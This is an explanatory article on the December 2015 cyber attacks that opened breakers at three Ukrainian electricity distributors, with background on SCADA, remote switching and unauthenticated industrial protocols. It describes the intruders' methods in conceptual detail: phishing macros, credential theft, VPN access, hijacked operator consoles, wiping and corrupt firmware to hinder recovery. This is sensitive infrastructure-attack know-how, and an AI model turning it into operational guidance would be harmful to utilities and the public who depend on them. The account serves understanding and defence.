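# The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid through its own remote-control systems

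## How a utility switches power remotely

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used them to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect or disconnect lines, transformers and groups of customers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, and SANS, a security training institute. The report describes the incidents as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause outages. On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation in Kyiv. It is the only known malware to have caused a blackout, according to Salazar, Castro and colleagues in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* (2024).

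Both attacks cut the power by opening breakers with remote commands, as utilities do in routine operation, without needing to damage grid equipment. Knowing how an ordinary command works makes the attacks easier to follow.

### One command, there and back

When a crew needs to repair a line, the dispatcher may first have to take it out of service. The dispatcher works at an operator console (called a human-machine interface, or HMI, in most of the sources), which shows a diagram of the local grid with a symbol for each breaker. At a distribution company, the program that produces the diagram is typically a distribution management system (DMS). It works with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system the control room uses to monitor and command distant equipment. The dispatcher selects the line's breaker on the diagram and chooses "open".

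Opening a breaker creates a gap that current can't cross, which cuts the power, and closing it restores the power. The word "open" misleads people who come from computing, where an open firewall lets traffic through. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains this difference.

The console passes the command to the SCADA server, the control room's central computer. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the rest of the route in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The server sends a message to a substation, the site where the utility changes voltage and switches lines, over a communication link that may be radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The message follows an industrial protocol, an agreed format that specifies which part of the message identifies the breaker and which part gives the action. Where the substation's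 wiring is older than the network, a small converter translates between the two. The Ukrainian distributors had such converters. If a converter fails, no remote command can reach the equipment behind it.

Inside the substation, the message reaches a remote terminal unit (RTU), a computer that carries out the control room's commands and sends back measurements. The RTU usually operates the breaker through a smaller controller wired to it. The breaker's contacts separate inside a chamber of insulating material, which stops the current and cuts power to the line.

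The controller then registers the breaker's new position, and the RTU reads it. The server polls its RTUs at fixed intervals, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and also checks for urgent alarms between polls. When the new reading arrives, the server logs it and the symbol on the console changes from closed to open. The whole exchange can take only seconds. The dispatcher sees only the symbol and relies on the messages behind it being accurate.

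The basic chain also doesn't check whether opening a particular breaker is a good idea. The dispatcher, or whoever is using the dispatcher's console, makes that judgement.

### What a breaker's place in the grid decides

Large power stations generate most electricity far from the people who use it. Transformers raise the voltage so that the transmission network can carry the power over long distances, and substations then lower it for the distribution network, which delivers it to customers. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) explains why transmission uses high voltage. The power in a line is the voltage times the current, P = V × I, but the power lost as heat grows with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold means the same power needs only a tenth of the current, which cuts the heating loss to a hundredth.

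A distribution network branches off the transmission network. Opening the breakers where it branches off cuts power to the customers beyond them but leaves the transmission network live, and closing the same breakers restores power. The three Ukrainian distributors were in roughly this position. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) puts the lost load at over 130 megawatts. E-ISAC and SANS rated the impact on the power system as low because the outage affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers for a few hours, but they said the companies probably rated it as high or critical.

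A whole grid can also collapse through a chain of failures, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If a big power station or a main transmission line drops out, neighbouring stations and lines take on its load. If the extra load is too much for them, automatic protection disconnects them as well and the imbalance grows. NIST describes a hypothetical case that begins with a communications fault. The microwave links of a transmission SCADA system fail, operators lose monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout over a large area that may also affect refineries, water treatment and pipelines. Afterwards, there may be no live network nearby to reconnect customers to. Operators then have to restart power stations and rebuild the grid piece by piece, which takes much longer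 than closing a few dozen breakers.

Protective relays provide the automatic protection. They measure the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and trip its breaker when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit. A relay acts on its local programming, without a command from the control room, because a short circuit can destroy a transformer before a dispatcher has read the alarm. The National Research Council compares breakers in this role to giant fuses.

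Relays offer little protection against an attacker who simply opens a breaker. A relay's job is to open breakers when the current is dangerous. Once a breaker has opened on command, the line is dead and carries no dangerous current, so a relay that detects short circuits does not act. Relays do protect equipment from damage, and equipment that survives an attack can be used again as soon as somebody closes the breaker.

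### Why utilities moved the switching to one room

Remote switching is older than computer networks. T&D World's *SCE Makes Headway with Substation Automation* dates remote control of substations at Southern California Edison, a large US utility, to the late 1940s. *Centralized supervision of a 65 kilovolt power network* (1958) describes a network that fed coal mines and coking plants through 20 unattended substations. Two control stations did all the switching. The system used about 10,000 telephone-type relays (simple electromechanical switches, not protective relays) to supervise 1,300 pieces of substation equipment.

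Central control reduces the number of staff a utility needs. Staffing one substation around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, so 20 substations would need more than 80, most with little to do on most days. Central control also shortens repairs. When a tree falls on a line and a relay trips the breaker, the dispatcher can see which breaker opened, send the crew to the right stretch of line, and feed the undamaged sections from another direction while the crew works. Without remote control, someone has to drive to a substation for each of those switching steps.

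Later software concentrated the work further. Ohrn and Kazemzadeh wrote in *Smartness in control*, an article from the equipment maker ABB, that the systems for running transmission and distribution had become powerful enough to put multiple applications on a single platform. This is plainly an improvement for dispatchers.

Remote switching also helps intruders, who could not open breakers from a distance if a utility worked all its switches by hand. E-ISAC and SANS judged that the three Ukrainian companies were particularly interesting targets because their level of automation allowed breakers at a number of substations to be opened remotely. Why the attackers chose these three in particular remains unknown. The spare equipment that utilities install against breakdowns does not help much against such an intruder, and NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.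 A backup server can take over from one that has failed, but it will pass on a false command just as the first server would.

### Who can send a command

A utility normally runs at least two computer networks. The office network carries email, billing and web browsing. The control network connects the consoles, the SCADA server and the links to the substations. A firewall between them is supposed to let through only the traffic the utility needs. According to NIST, a missing or badly configured firewall lets malware and attacks spread from one network to the other.

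Cutting the connection altogether would be safer, but planners and managers use it to get data from the grid, equipment vendors use it to do maintenance from their own premises, and engineers use it to diagnose faults in distant substations without travelling there. In NIST's worked example of a SCADA system, the corporate network can reach every control centre, and staff can reach the field sites remotely for troubleshooting.

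Such remote access often runs through a virtual private network, or VPN, an encrypted tunnel from an outside computer into the inner network. The encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but doesn't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. Whitehead and colleagues at Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories caution that a VPN is only as secure as the devices at its ends. They recommend two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password.

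Once a message is on the control network, often nothing checks where it came from. NIST states that many industrial protocols have no authentication at any level, and that most have no built-in way to detect whether a message was altered in transit. The receiving RTU carries out any well-formed command for a breaker that exists, and it cannot distinguish the control room's message from a copy sent by another machine.

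This design was more reasonable than it now sounds. As Salazar and colleagues recount, the early protocols ran over serial lines that connected a control room directly to its substations, and hardly anyone else could send messages on those lines. One early standard, IEC 101, later gained a companion for internet-style networks, IEC 104. Utilities in Europe and parts of Asia and the Middle East use both, while those in North America mostly use a protocol called DNP3. Utilities generally run the newer versions over private networks leased from telecommunications companies, so in principle nobody can reach the links from the public internet. That isolation no longer protects the links once an intruder gets inside the network.

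In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that secure versions of industrial protocols had been available for over two decades but many operators still did not use them. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that one large reason is the fear that the change will interrupt service. Some operators instead "wrap" the old protocol by leaving it in place and adding a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network, but messages beyond the gateway are as unprotected as before.

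How much this weakness matters depends on where the false command starts. Authentication between machines identifies the computer that sent a message, not the person using it. In 2015 the commands came through the utilities' own control software, so authentication would probably have accepted them. The open protocols matter more when malware composes its own messages to substation equipment, as Industroyer did in 2016.

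### Losing sight of the grid and losing command of it

Commands and status readings travel through mostly the same hardware, but either can fail without the other. Engineers call the failure of commands loss of control and the failure of status readings loss of view.

MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a US non-profit's public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a lasting loss of visibility that someone has to repair on site, for instance by restarting equipment. The physical process may continue undisturbed, so every customer can have power while the control room's screens are blank. MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) covers temporary loss, where the display returns once the interference stops. In MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020), operators cannot issue any commands, even after the attacker has stopped interfering.

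In 2015, Whitehead and colleagues write, the Ukrainian dispatchers could at first watch the intruders operate their consoles but could not stop them. Other attacks have taken away both view and control at once. In 2026 attackers changed the passwords on controllers that several US water utilities had left reachable from the internet. MITRE reports that the utilities could then neither monitor nor control equipment such as water towers and pumping stations.

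E-ISAC and SANS attribute the Ukrainian blackout to the attackers' manipulation of the control system and the operators' loss of control. The loss of view followed when the attackers erased SCADA computers, and it only delayed the restoration.

A dispatcher who cannot see the state of the grid has less control than the equipment would allow. A command to close a breaker might still get through, but if the dispatcher cannot tell whether the line beyond it is damaged or a repair crew is working on it, the safe course is to leave the breaker open until someone at the substation has checked.

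## December 2015: intruders operate three utilities' control rooms

The three utilities were oblenergos, or regional electricity distribution companies: Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around the capital; Prykarpattyaoblenergo, in the Ivano-Frankivsk region of western Ukraine; and Chernivtsioblenergo, to the south-east of that region on the Romanian border. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months when they switched off substations on 23 December 2015. They opened the breakers mostly with software the companies had installed for their own staff.

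Much of the public account comes from a small number of witnesses. In early 2016 a US interagency team travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff and managers at six organisations. The trip led to two alerts, the fuller of which is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), from ICS-CERT, then the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. The team relied on the interviews and some documents, which it found consistent with one another, and did not independently review technical evidence.

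E-ISAC and SANS had slightly more evidence. SANS staff saw malware samples and some logs from the control systems, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack and no logs from the substation devices. They were sceptical at first because utilities often blame malware for ordinary faults. By January 2016, they had high confidence that the attack was deliberate and coordinated, as SANS reported in *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) and Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) followed with longer reconstructions. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, analysed malware samples itself, but for the events of the day both reports mostly compile what others had published, so agreement among these accounts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

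### An email and one click

The intrusion began with emails, the earliest round of which ICS-CERT dates to March 2015. Whitehead and colleagues describe Excel or Word attachments that looked like official correspondence from the Energy Ministry. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that one subject line read "Mobilization". Ukraine was fighting a war in the east that summer, so an office worker would have had good reason to open an email with that subject.

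The attachment prompted the user to enable macros, which are small programs inside an Office document. Office can block macros until the user allows them, because a macro can do much of what any other program can. Once the user enabled them, the document installed a program called BlackEnergy 3. E-ISAC and SANS point out that this step used a normal feature of Office and exploited no flaw. Antivirus software didn't reliably help. Idaho National Laboratory reports that 16 of 52 antivirus products recognised the malicious file in an earlier email, from May 2014, but that the infection still succeeded.

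BlackEnergy is a remote-access trojan, a hidden program that lets an outsider use the computer it runs on. Once installed, it connects to the attackers' server using the same kind of traffic as a web browser. Firewalls mostly block connections from outside, but this one starts from inside, and it doesn't stand out because office computers open web connections all day. Over this connection, the attackers can then send plug-ins that collect saved passwords, record keystrokes and map neighbouring machines.

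The sources disagree about when the intrusion began. Booz Allen identifies a phishing email sent to Prykarpattyaoblenergo on 12 May 2014, the same day that similar emails went to all six of Ukraine's state railway operators, and Idaho National Laboratory considers that month the likely start of the intruders' access. Ukraine's deputy energy minister said only that the attackers had been collecting information for at least six months. March 2015 is the safer date for the start of the campaign that led to the blackout, because Booz Allen acknowledges that the 2014 emails may have been part of a broad effort to gather intelligence, with the plan to cut the power coming later.

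The power companies were among many targets. Booz Allen found ten related attacks between May 2014 and January 2016. The targets included five regional governments, the state archive of the Chernivtsi region, a mining company and several television broadcasters. In March 2015 the attackers sent the broadcasters an infected spreadsheet, and later that month they sent the same file to electricity companies in western Ukraine. They wiped the broadcasters' computers around election day that October.

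### From the office network to the control network

The infected machines were on the companies' office networks. Booz Allen notes that all three companies had firewalls between these and their control networks, but Whitehead and colleagues add that the firewall rules were badly configured. The intruders reached the control networks by logging in the way an employee would.

They needed passwords for that. In a Windows office network, a central server called a domain controller keeps the list of user accounts and checks each login. Someone who takes over that server can recover other people's credentials and create new accounts. At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, this server was among the machines the attackers compromised, and Whitehead and colleagues suggest that they may have worked out its passwords by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidates. At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers intercepted passwords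 by a method nobody has identified.

Based on what the BlackEnergy malware can do, Booz Allen infers that its plug-ins probably captured the first credentials. But Whitehead and colleagues report no indication of the password-stealing plug-in in the companies' networks, and ICS-CERT lists the method as unknown.

In one case the intruders' first action was to create new accounts and grant them privileges. According to ICS-CERT, an administrator who was watching for new accounts would have had weeks of warning. Once the intruders had working logins, they had less use for malware. E-ISAC and SANS think they probably moved away from the infected machines quickly and carried on as apparently authorised users. In the records, the use of a stolen login looks much like legitimate use, and an intruder with several logins can lose one and still have access.

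The most valuable credentials were those for the control network's VPN, which required only a user name and password. Booz Allen calls the lack of two-factor authentication for remote access the companies' biggest security failure.

### Learning three different systems

The companies used three different distribution management system (DMS) products. According to E-ISAC and SANS, the intruders operated these systems with the access they had and did not exploit a flaw in any of them.

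Nothing in the DMS malfunctioned during the 2015 attack, which is probably the most important technical fact about it. The intruders opened breakers through an account that had the right to open them, so no software update from a DMS vendor would have prevented the attack. The method didn't depend on one vendor's product, and E-ISAC and SANS see nothing in it that was specific to Ukrainian infrastructure.

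The intruders had to learn three systems, which took time. Booz Allen observes that utilities often customise their control systems, so general knowledge of a product would not have been enough, and the intruders probably used their access to study each company's own screens and configuration. But vendors design a distribution management system so that a dispatcher can quickly find the right breaker on a diagram and open it, which makes the diagram fairly clear to an intruder too.

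Booz Allen doubts that the intruders used BlackEnergy's scanning tools in the control network. Scanning sends unexpected messages to every device, and these can make control equipment fail, which might have exposed the intruders. There is little direct evidence about this stage, because activity in the control network left few traces and E-ISAC and SANS found no sign in press reports that the companies monitored it for intruders. Investigators have largely inferred the preparation from how smoothly the switching went.

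Whitehead and colleagues report that, before the day of the attack, the intruders had compromised operator consoles at at least 17 local dispatch centres, which connect to more than 50 substations. A distribution company usually has a head office and several branches, and dispatchers at a branch may run the substations in their own district. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that this kind of attack may work best from the local centres, where the path from the SCADA server to the substations is most direct. Because each centre connected to about three substations on average, the intruders had to prepare and operate many consoles to cause one large outage.

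### An hour of switching

The switching began at about 3:30 p.m. local time and lasted about an hour. The accounts differ by a few minutes on when each company came under attack.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 | Intruders open the first breaker, at Chernivtsioblenergo | Idaho National Laboratory; Whitehead and colleagues give the time without naming the company |
| 3:31 or 3:35 | The attack on a second company begins, at Kyivoblenergo | 3:31 in Whitehead and colleagues, who name no company; 3:35 in Idaho National Laboratory and E-ISAC and SANS |
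| About 4:00, or 4:06 | The attack on a third company begins, at Prykarpattyaoblenergo | About 4:00 in Whitehead and colleagues, who name no company; 4:06 in Idaho National Laboratory |
| 4:10 | Staff at one company disable an administrator account; the intruders continue with another | Whitehead and colleagues |
| After 4:10 | Staff shut down the whole SCADA system, and then the VPN | Whitehead and colleagues |
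| About 4:30 | The switching ends | Idaho National Laboratory |

The order of the companies is less certain than it looks in the table. Sobczak and Behr place the first outage, at 3:30, in the city of Ivano-Frankivsk. That is Prykarpattyaoblenergo's territory, but Idaho National Laboratory lists that company last. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the press learned about Prykarpattyaoblenergo first. It was the only company to have reported an outage when Ukrinform's *Ukrainian power companies attacked by hackers* appeared. ICS-CERT says only that the attacks started within 30 minutes of each other.

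The intruders opened breakers in two ways. At Chernivtsioblenergo and Prykarpattyaoblenergo, according to Idaho National Laboratory, they took over the dispatchers' computers. They used remote-administration software already installed for legitimate use, which sends an image of the screen to a person elsewhere and passes that person's mouse movements and keystrokes back. The dispatchers saw the cursor cross the diagram, select a breaker and open it, while their own mouse and keyboard did nothing. Someone in one control room filmed it. ICS-CERT reports that the intruders opened most of the breakers this way.

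At Kyivoblenergo, the intruders opened breakers from their own copy of the DMS client instead of taking over a dispatcher's screen. The client is the program on each workstation that passes dispatchers' instructions to a central server. The intruders ran a correctly configured copy on a remote computer and connected it to the company's server through the VPN. A dispatcher would presumably have seen breaker symbols change with nobody in the room touching anything. Unplugging the control room's workstations would not have helped, since the commands did not pass through them. Sobczak and Behr describe moving cursors at all three companies, but Idaho National Laboratory's more specific account reports them only at the other two.

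People did the switching by hand. Whitehead and colleagues found no evidence of automation and describe cursor movements like a person's. Several people must have been involved, because 17 dispatch centres came under attack in about an hour, and the employees whom ICS-CERT interviewed also described multiple operators. Idaho National Laboratory's count of at least 57 substations works out to nearly one a minute.

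At 4:10 p.m., dispatchers at one company disabled the administrator account that the intruders were using on the consoles. This left the intruders' connection open, and they went on opening breakers with a second administrator account. Staff then shut down the SCADA system, which stopped the intruders from sending commands but also took away the company's own remote control, and finally closed the VPN. One company cut off remote access in time to save a single substation.

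Around the time of the switching, the intruders also changed passwords, wiped computers, disabled devices at substations and flooded phone lines with calls. These actions made recovery harder but did not open the breakers.

### What BlackEnergy contributed

As E-ISAC and SANS point out, neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk, the wiper that the intruders used to erase computers, contained the components needed to cause the outage. Erasing a control room's computers does not open the breakers. Early press reports nevertheless widely attributed the blackout to BlackEnergy, and some reference works still treat malware as the main cause. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, attributes the outages to KillDisk. This idea had some basis, because on Windows machines KillDisk deleted a process connected with the converters that link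 control rooms to substation equipment.

All three companies told the US team that they had found BlackEnergy on their networks, but ICS-CERT concluded in March 2016 that it could draw "no definitive link" between the malware and the outage. It wrote that any remote-access trojan would have worked and that the attack used none of BlackEnergy's unique capabilities. If BlackEnergy played a part, it was most likely in the reconnaissance and preparation. E-ISAC and SANS, however, treat it as the tool that gave the intruders their initial access.

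The evidence that BlackEnergy gave the intruders their initial access is good but circumstantial. It was present at all three companies, and it arrived by email months before the blackout, when the intruders would have needed a way in. But Idaho National Laboratory lists two other backdoors, one on machines at Prykarpattyaoblenergo and one at Chernivtsioblenergo, and either could have provided the same access. BlackEnergy also infected organisations that never lost power, so an infection was not enough to cause a blackout.

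US officials were later more definite. In a January 2022 joint advisory on Russian hacking, in a passage that Security Magazine reproduces, CISA, FBI and NSA (2022) state that the attackers deployed BlackEnergy to steal user credentials. The passage gives no evidence for this, but it fits the view of E-ISAC and SANS, since stealing credentials is a way of gaining access. The remaining uncertainty is whether the passwords came through BlackEnergy or by some other route. The investigators agree that people cut the power by opening the breakers through the companies' control systems.

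E-ISAC and SANS worried that a utility that mistakenly blamed BlackEnergy for the blackout might search its computers for the malware, find nothing and conclude that it was safe.

### Reconciling the figures

Published figures for the number of people affected range from 80,000 to more than 230,000, mostly because the sources counted different things.

The best-supported figure is about 225,000 customers, which covers all three companies and comes from the US team's interviews. The lowest figure, about 80,000, covers only Kyivoblenergo and comes from an early notice to its customers, according to E-ISAC and SANS. If both are right, about 145,000 customers of the other two companies lost power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives a figure of more than 230,000 residents. A customer is normally an account, such as a household or a business,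 and a household often has several people in it, so 225,000 customers should mean considerably more than 230,000 residents. It seems likely that somebody rounded the customer figure up and changed the unit.

Sources differ on how many substations were affected. E-ISAC and SANS report that at least 27 went offline across the three companies and that the true number is probably higher. It must be higher, because they also report that Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30 for three hours, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. ICS-CERT reports that intruders operated breakers at more than 50 substations, and Idaho National Laboratory gives a count of at least 57, citing a *Wired* article.

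Adding 30 and 27 gives 57, which is consistent with "more than 50". The 27 may have been the count for one or both of the other companies, and E-ISAC and SANS may have mistaken it for the total. This explanation isn't in any of the sources, and the match could be a coincidence. Either way, "more than 50" is the figure to use for all three companies together.

Some popular accounts attribute the 30 substations, along with the whole 230,000, to Prykarpattyaoblenergo. E-ISAC and SANS attribute the 30 to Kyivoblenergo, and they give a breakdown by voltage and a starting time of 3:35 p.m., which matches the time Idaho National Laboratory gives for that company. Their version is more likely to be right. The popular accounts probably named Prykarpattyaoblenergo because it was the best-known victim. On 24 December a Ukrainian news outlet was already reporting that half of the Ivano-Frankivsk region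 had lost power.

Accounts also differ on how many oblenergos the intruders entered. Whitehead and colleagues write that the attack was directed at six, three of which kept their power. ICS-CERT, which they cite, describes those three as organisations, some of them from other sectors, so only the three blacked-out companies are certain to have been oblenergos.

### The attribution to Sandworm

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia almost at once. E-ISAC and SANS declined to name anybody, and in September 2016 Booz Allen wrote that there was "no smoking gun". Its technical clues were an internet provider based in Russia and the flood of phone calls, which also came from Russia. Attackers can rent servers and phone lines in other countries, so neither clue proves much.

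BlackEnergy was also weak evidence. It first appeared in 2007 as a tool for overloading websites. Attackers used it against Georgian networks during the 2008 war with Russia, and in 2011 criminals used a later version against Russian and Ukrainian banks. Booz Allen gave more weight to how the intruders in Ukraine had behaved. They had spent many months gaining access to the companies, then revealed themselves in one afternoon and made no money from it. Criminals would have had little reason to do that. Booz Allen concluded that a state-backed group was highly likely to be responsible.

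The name Sandworm came from the security firm iSight Partners, which had been following a group that used BlackEnergy. iSight published its attribution of the attack to Sandworm in January 2016, although Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian state-connected hacker group Sandworm takes offline Ukraine’s energy grid* dates the attribution to 23 December 2015, the day of the attack. The attribution relied on BlackEnergy, the one piece of malware whose role in the outage ICS-CERT could not confirm. But BlackEnergy could help identify the intruders even if they didn't need it to open the breakers.

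For years, the US government said nothing publicly about who was responsible. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment of six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Researchers call the unit Sandworm. The charges allege destructive attacks on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 and December 2016, using tools that included BlackEnergy, KillDisk and Industroyer.

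On 20 July 2021 the US government added a note to its public alert of February 2016, attributing the campaign to "Russian nation-state cyber actors". The current version of the alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), includes the note, which doesn't name the GRU or Sandworm and gives no evidence. In the original release of 25 February 2016, ICS-CERT had attributed the attack only to "external cyber-attackers".

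The security company ISSP linked the 2016 Kyiv outage to the 2015 blackout and to other attacks in Ukraine, UNIAN reported. The joint US advisory of January 2022 also attributes both attacks to the same Russian state actors. The publicly available technical evidence would not be enough on its own to establish who was responsible, but the indictment, the advisory and the choice of targets all point to Russian state actors, and no source here proposes another serious suspect.

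### Why these three companies

Several theories try to explain the attack as a whole, and they do better with its timing than with the choice of companies.

The most popular theory is that the attack was revenge for a blackout in Crimea, the peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014 and that still got about 70 percent of its electricity from Ukraine. On 21 and 22 November 2015, saboteurs damaged four pylons and Crimea lost power for more than six hours. The attack on the oblenergos came a month later. Sobczak and Behr add that on 22 December, a holiday for energy workers, Vladimir Putin had praised those who kept the lights on in Crimea. But the intruders were in the Ukrainian networks long before November, so the blackout could explain the timing of the attack but not why they already had access. Booz Allen points out that if the theory is right, Russia may have been gaining access to essential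 services to use when an occasion arose.

Another theory is that the blackout was a warning to Ukrainian politicians, who had proposed nationalising Russian-owned assets, including stakes in electricity distributors. Booz Allen finds this unconvincing because the proposal had not been major news since the spring. Sobczak and Behr report that Russian businessmen, one of them a reported ally of Putin, held majority stakes in two of the three companies. That makes the companies odd targets for Russia on almost any theory, though the attackers may not have known or cared who owned them.

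Booz Allen also considers whether the attackers had a broader aim of weakening confidence in the Ukrainian government. This fits the wide range of victims in the earlier attacks, but it would fit an attack on nearly any Ukrainian utility equally well. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist whom Sobczak and Behr interviewed, thought the attack might have been a demonstration or a field test, since attackers who wanted to do serious harm would have chosen completely different targets. The day was mild for December, and the affected areas were mostly rural and used to power cuts.

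E-ISAC and SANS list practical reasons an attacker might choose a target, such as central control points, a low risk of discovery, and systems shared between several companies. The last reason fits badly with the utilities' use of three different DMS products. They also raise the possibility, which other theories tend to skip, that the attackers gained access to many Ukrainian organisations first and only then thought of attacking the power system. In that case, the choice of companies may have depended less on politics than on which employees opened the attachment and which of their employers had breakers that could be opened remotely.

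## December 2015: sabotage of the recovery and restoration by hand

A dispatcher can close a breaker by remote command as quickly as an intruder can open it. If the three companies' control systems had still been usable when the switching ended at about 4:30 p.m., most customers could have had power again within minutes. The intruders prevented this by sabotaging the computers, the links to the substations, the backup power and the telephones. ICS-CERT concluded that the intruders expected restoration work and were trying to interfere with it.

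### What each act of sabotage took away

The intruders set up some of the sabotage before the blackout. Control rooms and data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, battery units that keep computers running when the mains fails. Administrators can schedule these units to switch off over the network. ICS-CERT reports that about 30 minutes before the first breaker opened at one company, the intruders used this function to schedule a shutdown of the main data centre for several hours later. Whitehead and colleagues identify the company as Kyivoblenergo and put the shutdown later that afternoon. Sobczak and Behr report that an unnamed company lost backup power to a critical control centre at 6 p.m. If this was the same event, it happened while Kyivoblenergo was still restoring power to its customers.

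The shutdown also made the wiper, KillDisk, more effective. KillDisk erased selected files and corrupted the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. A computer that is already on doesn't need the record and may keep running for hours after it is corrupted, but it can't start again after losing power. ICS-CERT notes that KillDisk took full effect when a computer rebooted.

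All three companies reported wiped machines. The intruders ran KillDisk on some machines, including servers and computers used by management, personnel, finance and control-system staff. E-ISAC and SANS add that on some machines it only deleted logs, which would have hindered investigators more than dispatchers. In at least one case it overwrote a Windows-based card inside an RTU, and Whitehead and colleagues report that the manufacturer couldn't repair the unit.

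Even computers that escaped the wiper weren't always usable, because in several cases the intruders had changed the passwords for key systems and staff couldn't log in during the recovery. According to *Defence in depth could have disrupted Ukraine power attack, says firm*, an IT World Canada article about Booz Allen's study, the intruders changed some workstation passwords before they opened the breakers. This would also have made it harder for staff to interrupt the switching.

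The most lasting damage was to the converters between the control rooms and the substation equipment. A converter runs on firmware, software stored in the device, which an authorised user can replace over the network. The intruders loaded corrupt firmware onto some converters and some network routers. The devices stopped working, and even the manufacturers couldn't repair them, so the companies had to replace them. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges", because repairing the control room's computers would not have restored remote control.

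Whitehead and colleagues say the number of ruined converters is unknown. ICS-CERT doesn't know how the intruders loaded the firmware, but thinks they may have used stolen logins. E-ISAC and SANS suspect the intruders wrote the firmware in advance, because the same firmware went to several sites within a short time. Both organizations are also highly confident that the intruders tested their methods before the attack.

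According to Whitehead and colleagues, the intruders also shut down the UPS for Prykarpattyaoblenergo's internal telephone exchange. ICS-CERT, which doesn't name the company, reports that this effectively cut off all internal communications with regional offices and substations. Telephones matter most when SCADA is down. A crew at a substation can see its own breakers but not the rest of the grid, so it needs a dispatcher to tell it which breakers to close and when.

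### The flood of calls

During the attack, automated calls from foreign numbers overwhelmed the companies' call centres. E-ISAC and SANS describe thousands of calls to one company, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that the calls disabled Kyivoblenergo's call centre for three hours. Polityuk (2016) reported in *Ukraine sees Russian hand in cyber attacks on power grid* that the energy ministry had found that the callers were inside Russia.

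ICS-CERT heard of a flood of phone calls at one company, while Whitehead and colleagues report floods at both Kyivoblenergo and Prykarpattyaoblenergo. It seems more likely that both were flooded, since Kyivoblenergo told its customers about a technical failure on its call line and Prykarpattyaoblenergo asked customers not to phone in about outages.

The sources disagree about the purpose of the calls. In January 2016, SANS described them as an attempt to stop customers from reporting outages. By March, E-ISAC and SANS thought it more likely that the intruders wanted to frustrate customers, who couldn't reach the company to find out what was happening. They based this view on a review of all the evidence but don't say which evidence changed their minds. Kessler, in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, gives both purposes without choosing between them.

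Kyivoblenergo later said publicly that the flood of phone calls had slowed its response. The company couldn't see the state of the grid without its operator consoles, and the flood kept it from taking calls about where the power was out. This is the best evidence of the flood's effect because it comes from the company itself, but it doesn't prove what the intruders intended.

There is reason to doubt that the intruders mainly wanted to hide the outages. Many dispatchers had watched the breakers open, and a company can locate the loss of a whole substation without hearing from individual customers. But once the screens were off, what the dispatchers had seen went out of date, and they could have learned from customers' calls whether power had actually returned to a district that should have had it. The flood of calls would have both hidden outages and made restoration harder to check, and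 the intruders may well have wanted both.

### Closing the breakers by hand

Whitehead and colleagues write that the companies eventually took all their SCADA systems offline and switched to manual operation, in which crews work the switches at the substations. This was the only way they could restore power.

Turning off SCADA doesn't cut anyone's power, because a breaker stays as it is until something moves it. The SANS analysis from January mentions many cases in which a utility lost its SCADA system for a time without any outage. With SCADA off, the intruders also couldn't use it to reopen a breaker that a crew had just closed.

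At the substations, the crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers. The intruders had ruined converters and hard drives but had done little damage to the grid itself, so the crews didn't have to replace transformers or rebuild lines first. Kyivoblenergo announced that all its customers had power again by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began. SANS reports that restoration took three to six hours across all the affected companies.

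ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for a control system being used against them. It credited the quick recovery to their experience running distribution systems by hand.

The public record contains little first-hand testimony from the people who did this work. Sobczak and Behr report that Prykarpattyaoblenergo's technical director said "outsiders" had tampered with the control systems and forced the company back to manual operation across its territory. Staff told local media that they were running the grid without SCADA because it was still infected. ICS-CERT published only a summary of the US team's interviews. One of the more vivid descriptions comes from an American official, Suzanne Spaulding of the Department of Homeland Security, whom E&E News quotes as crediting "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

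### How large the blackout was

The companies lost over 130 megawatts of load, according to Whitehead and colleagues. UNIAN reported that Ukraine generated 15.4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in December 2015, an average of about 20.7 gigawatts, so the blackout removed about 0.6 percent of the national load.

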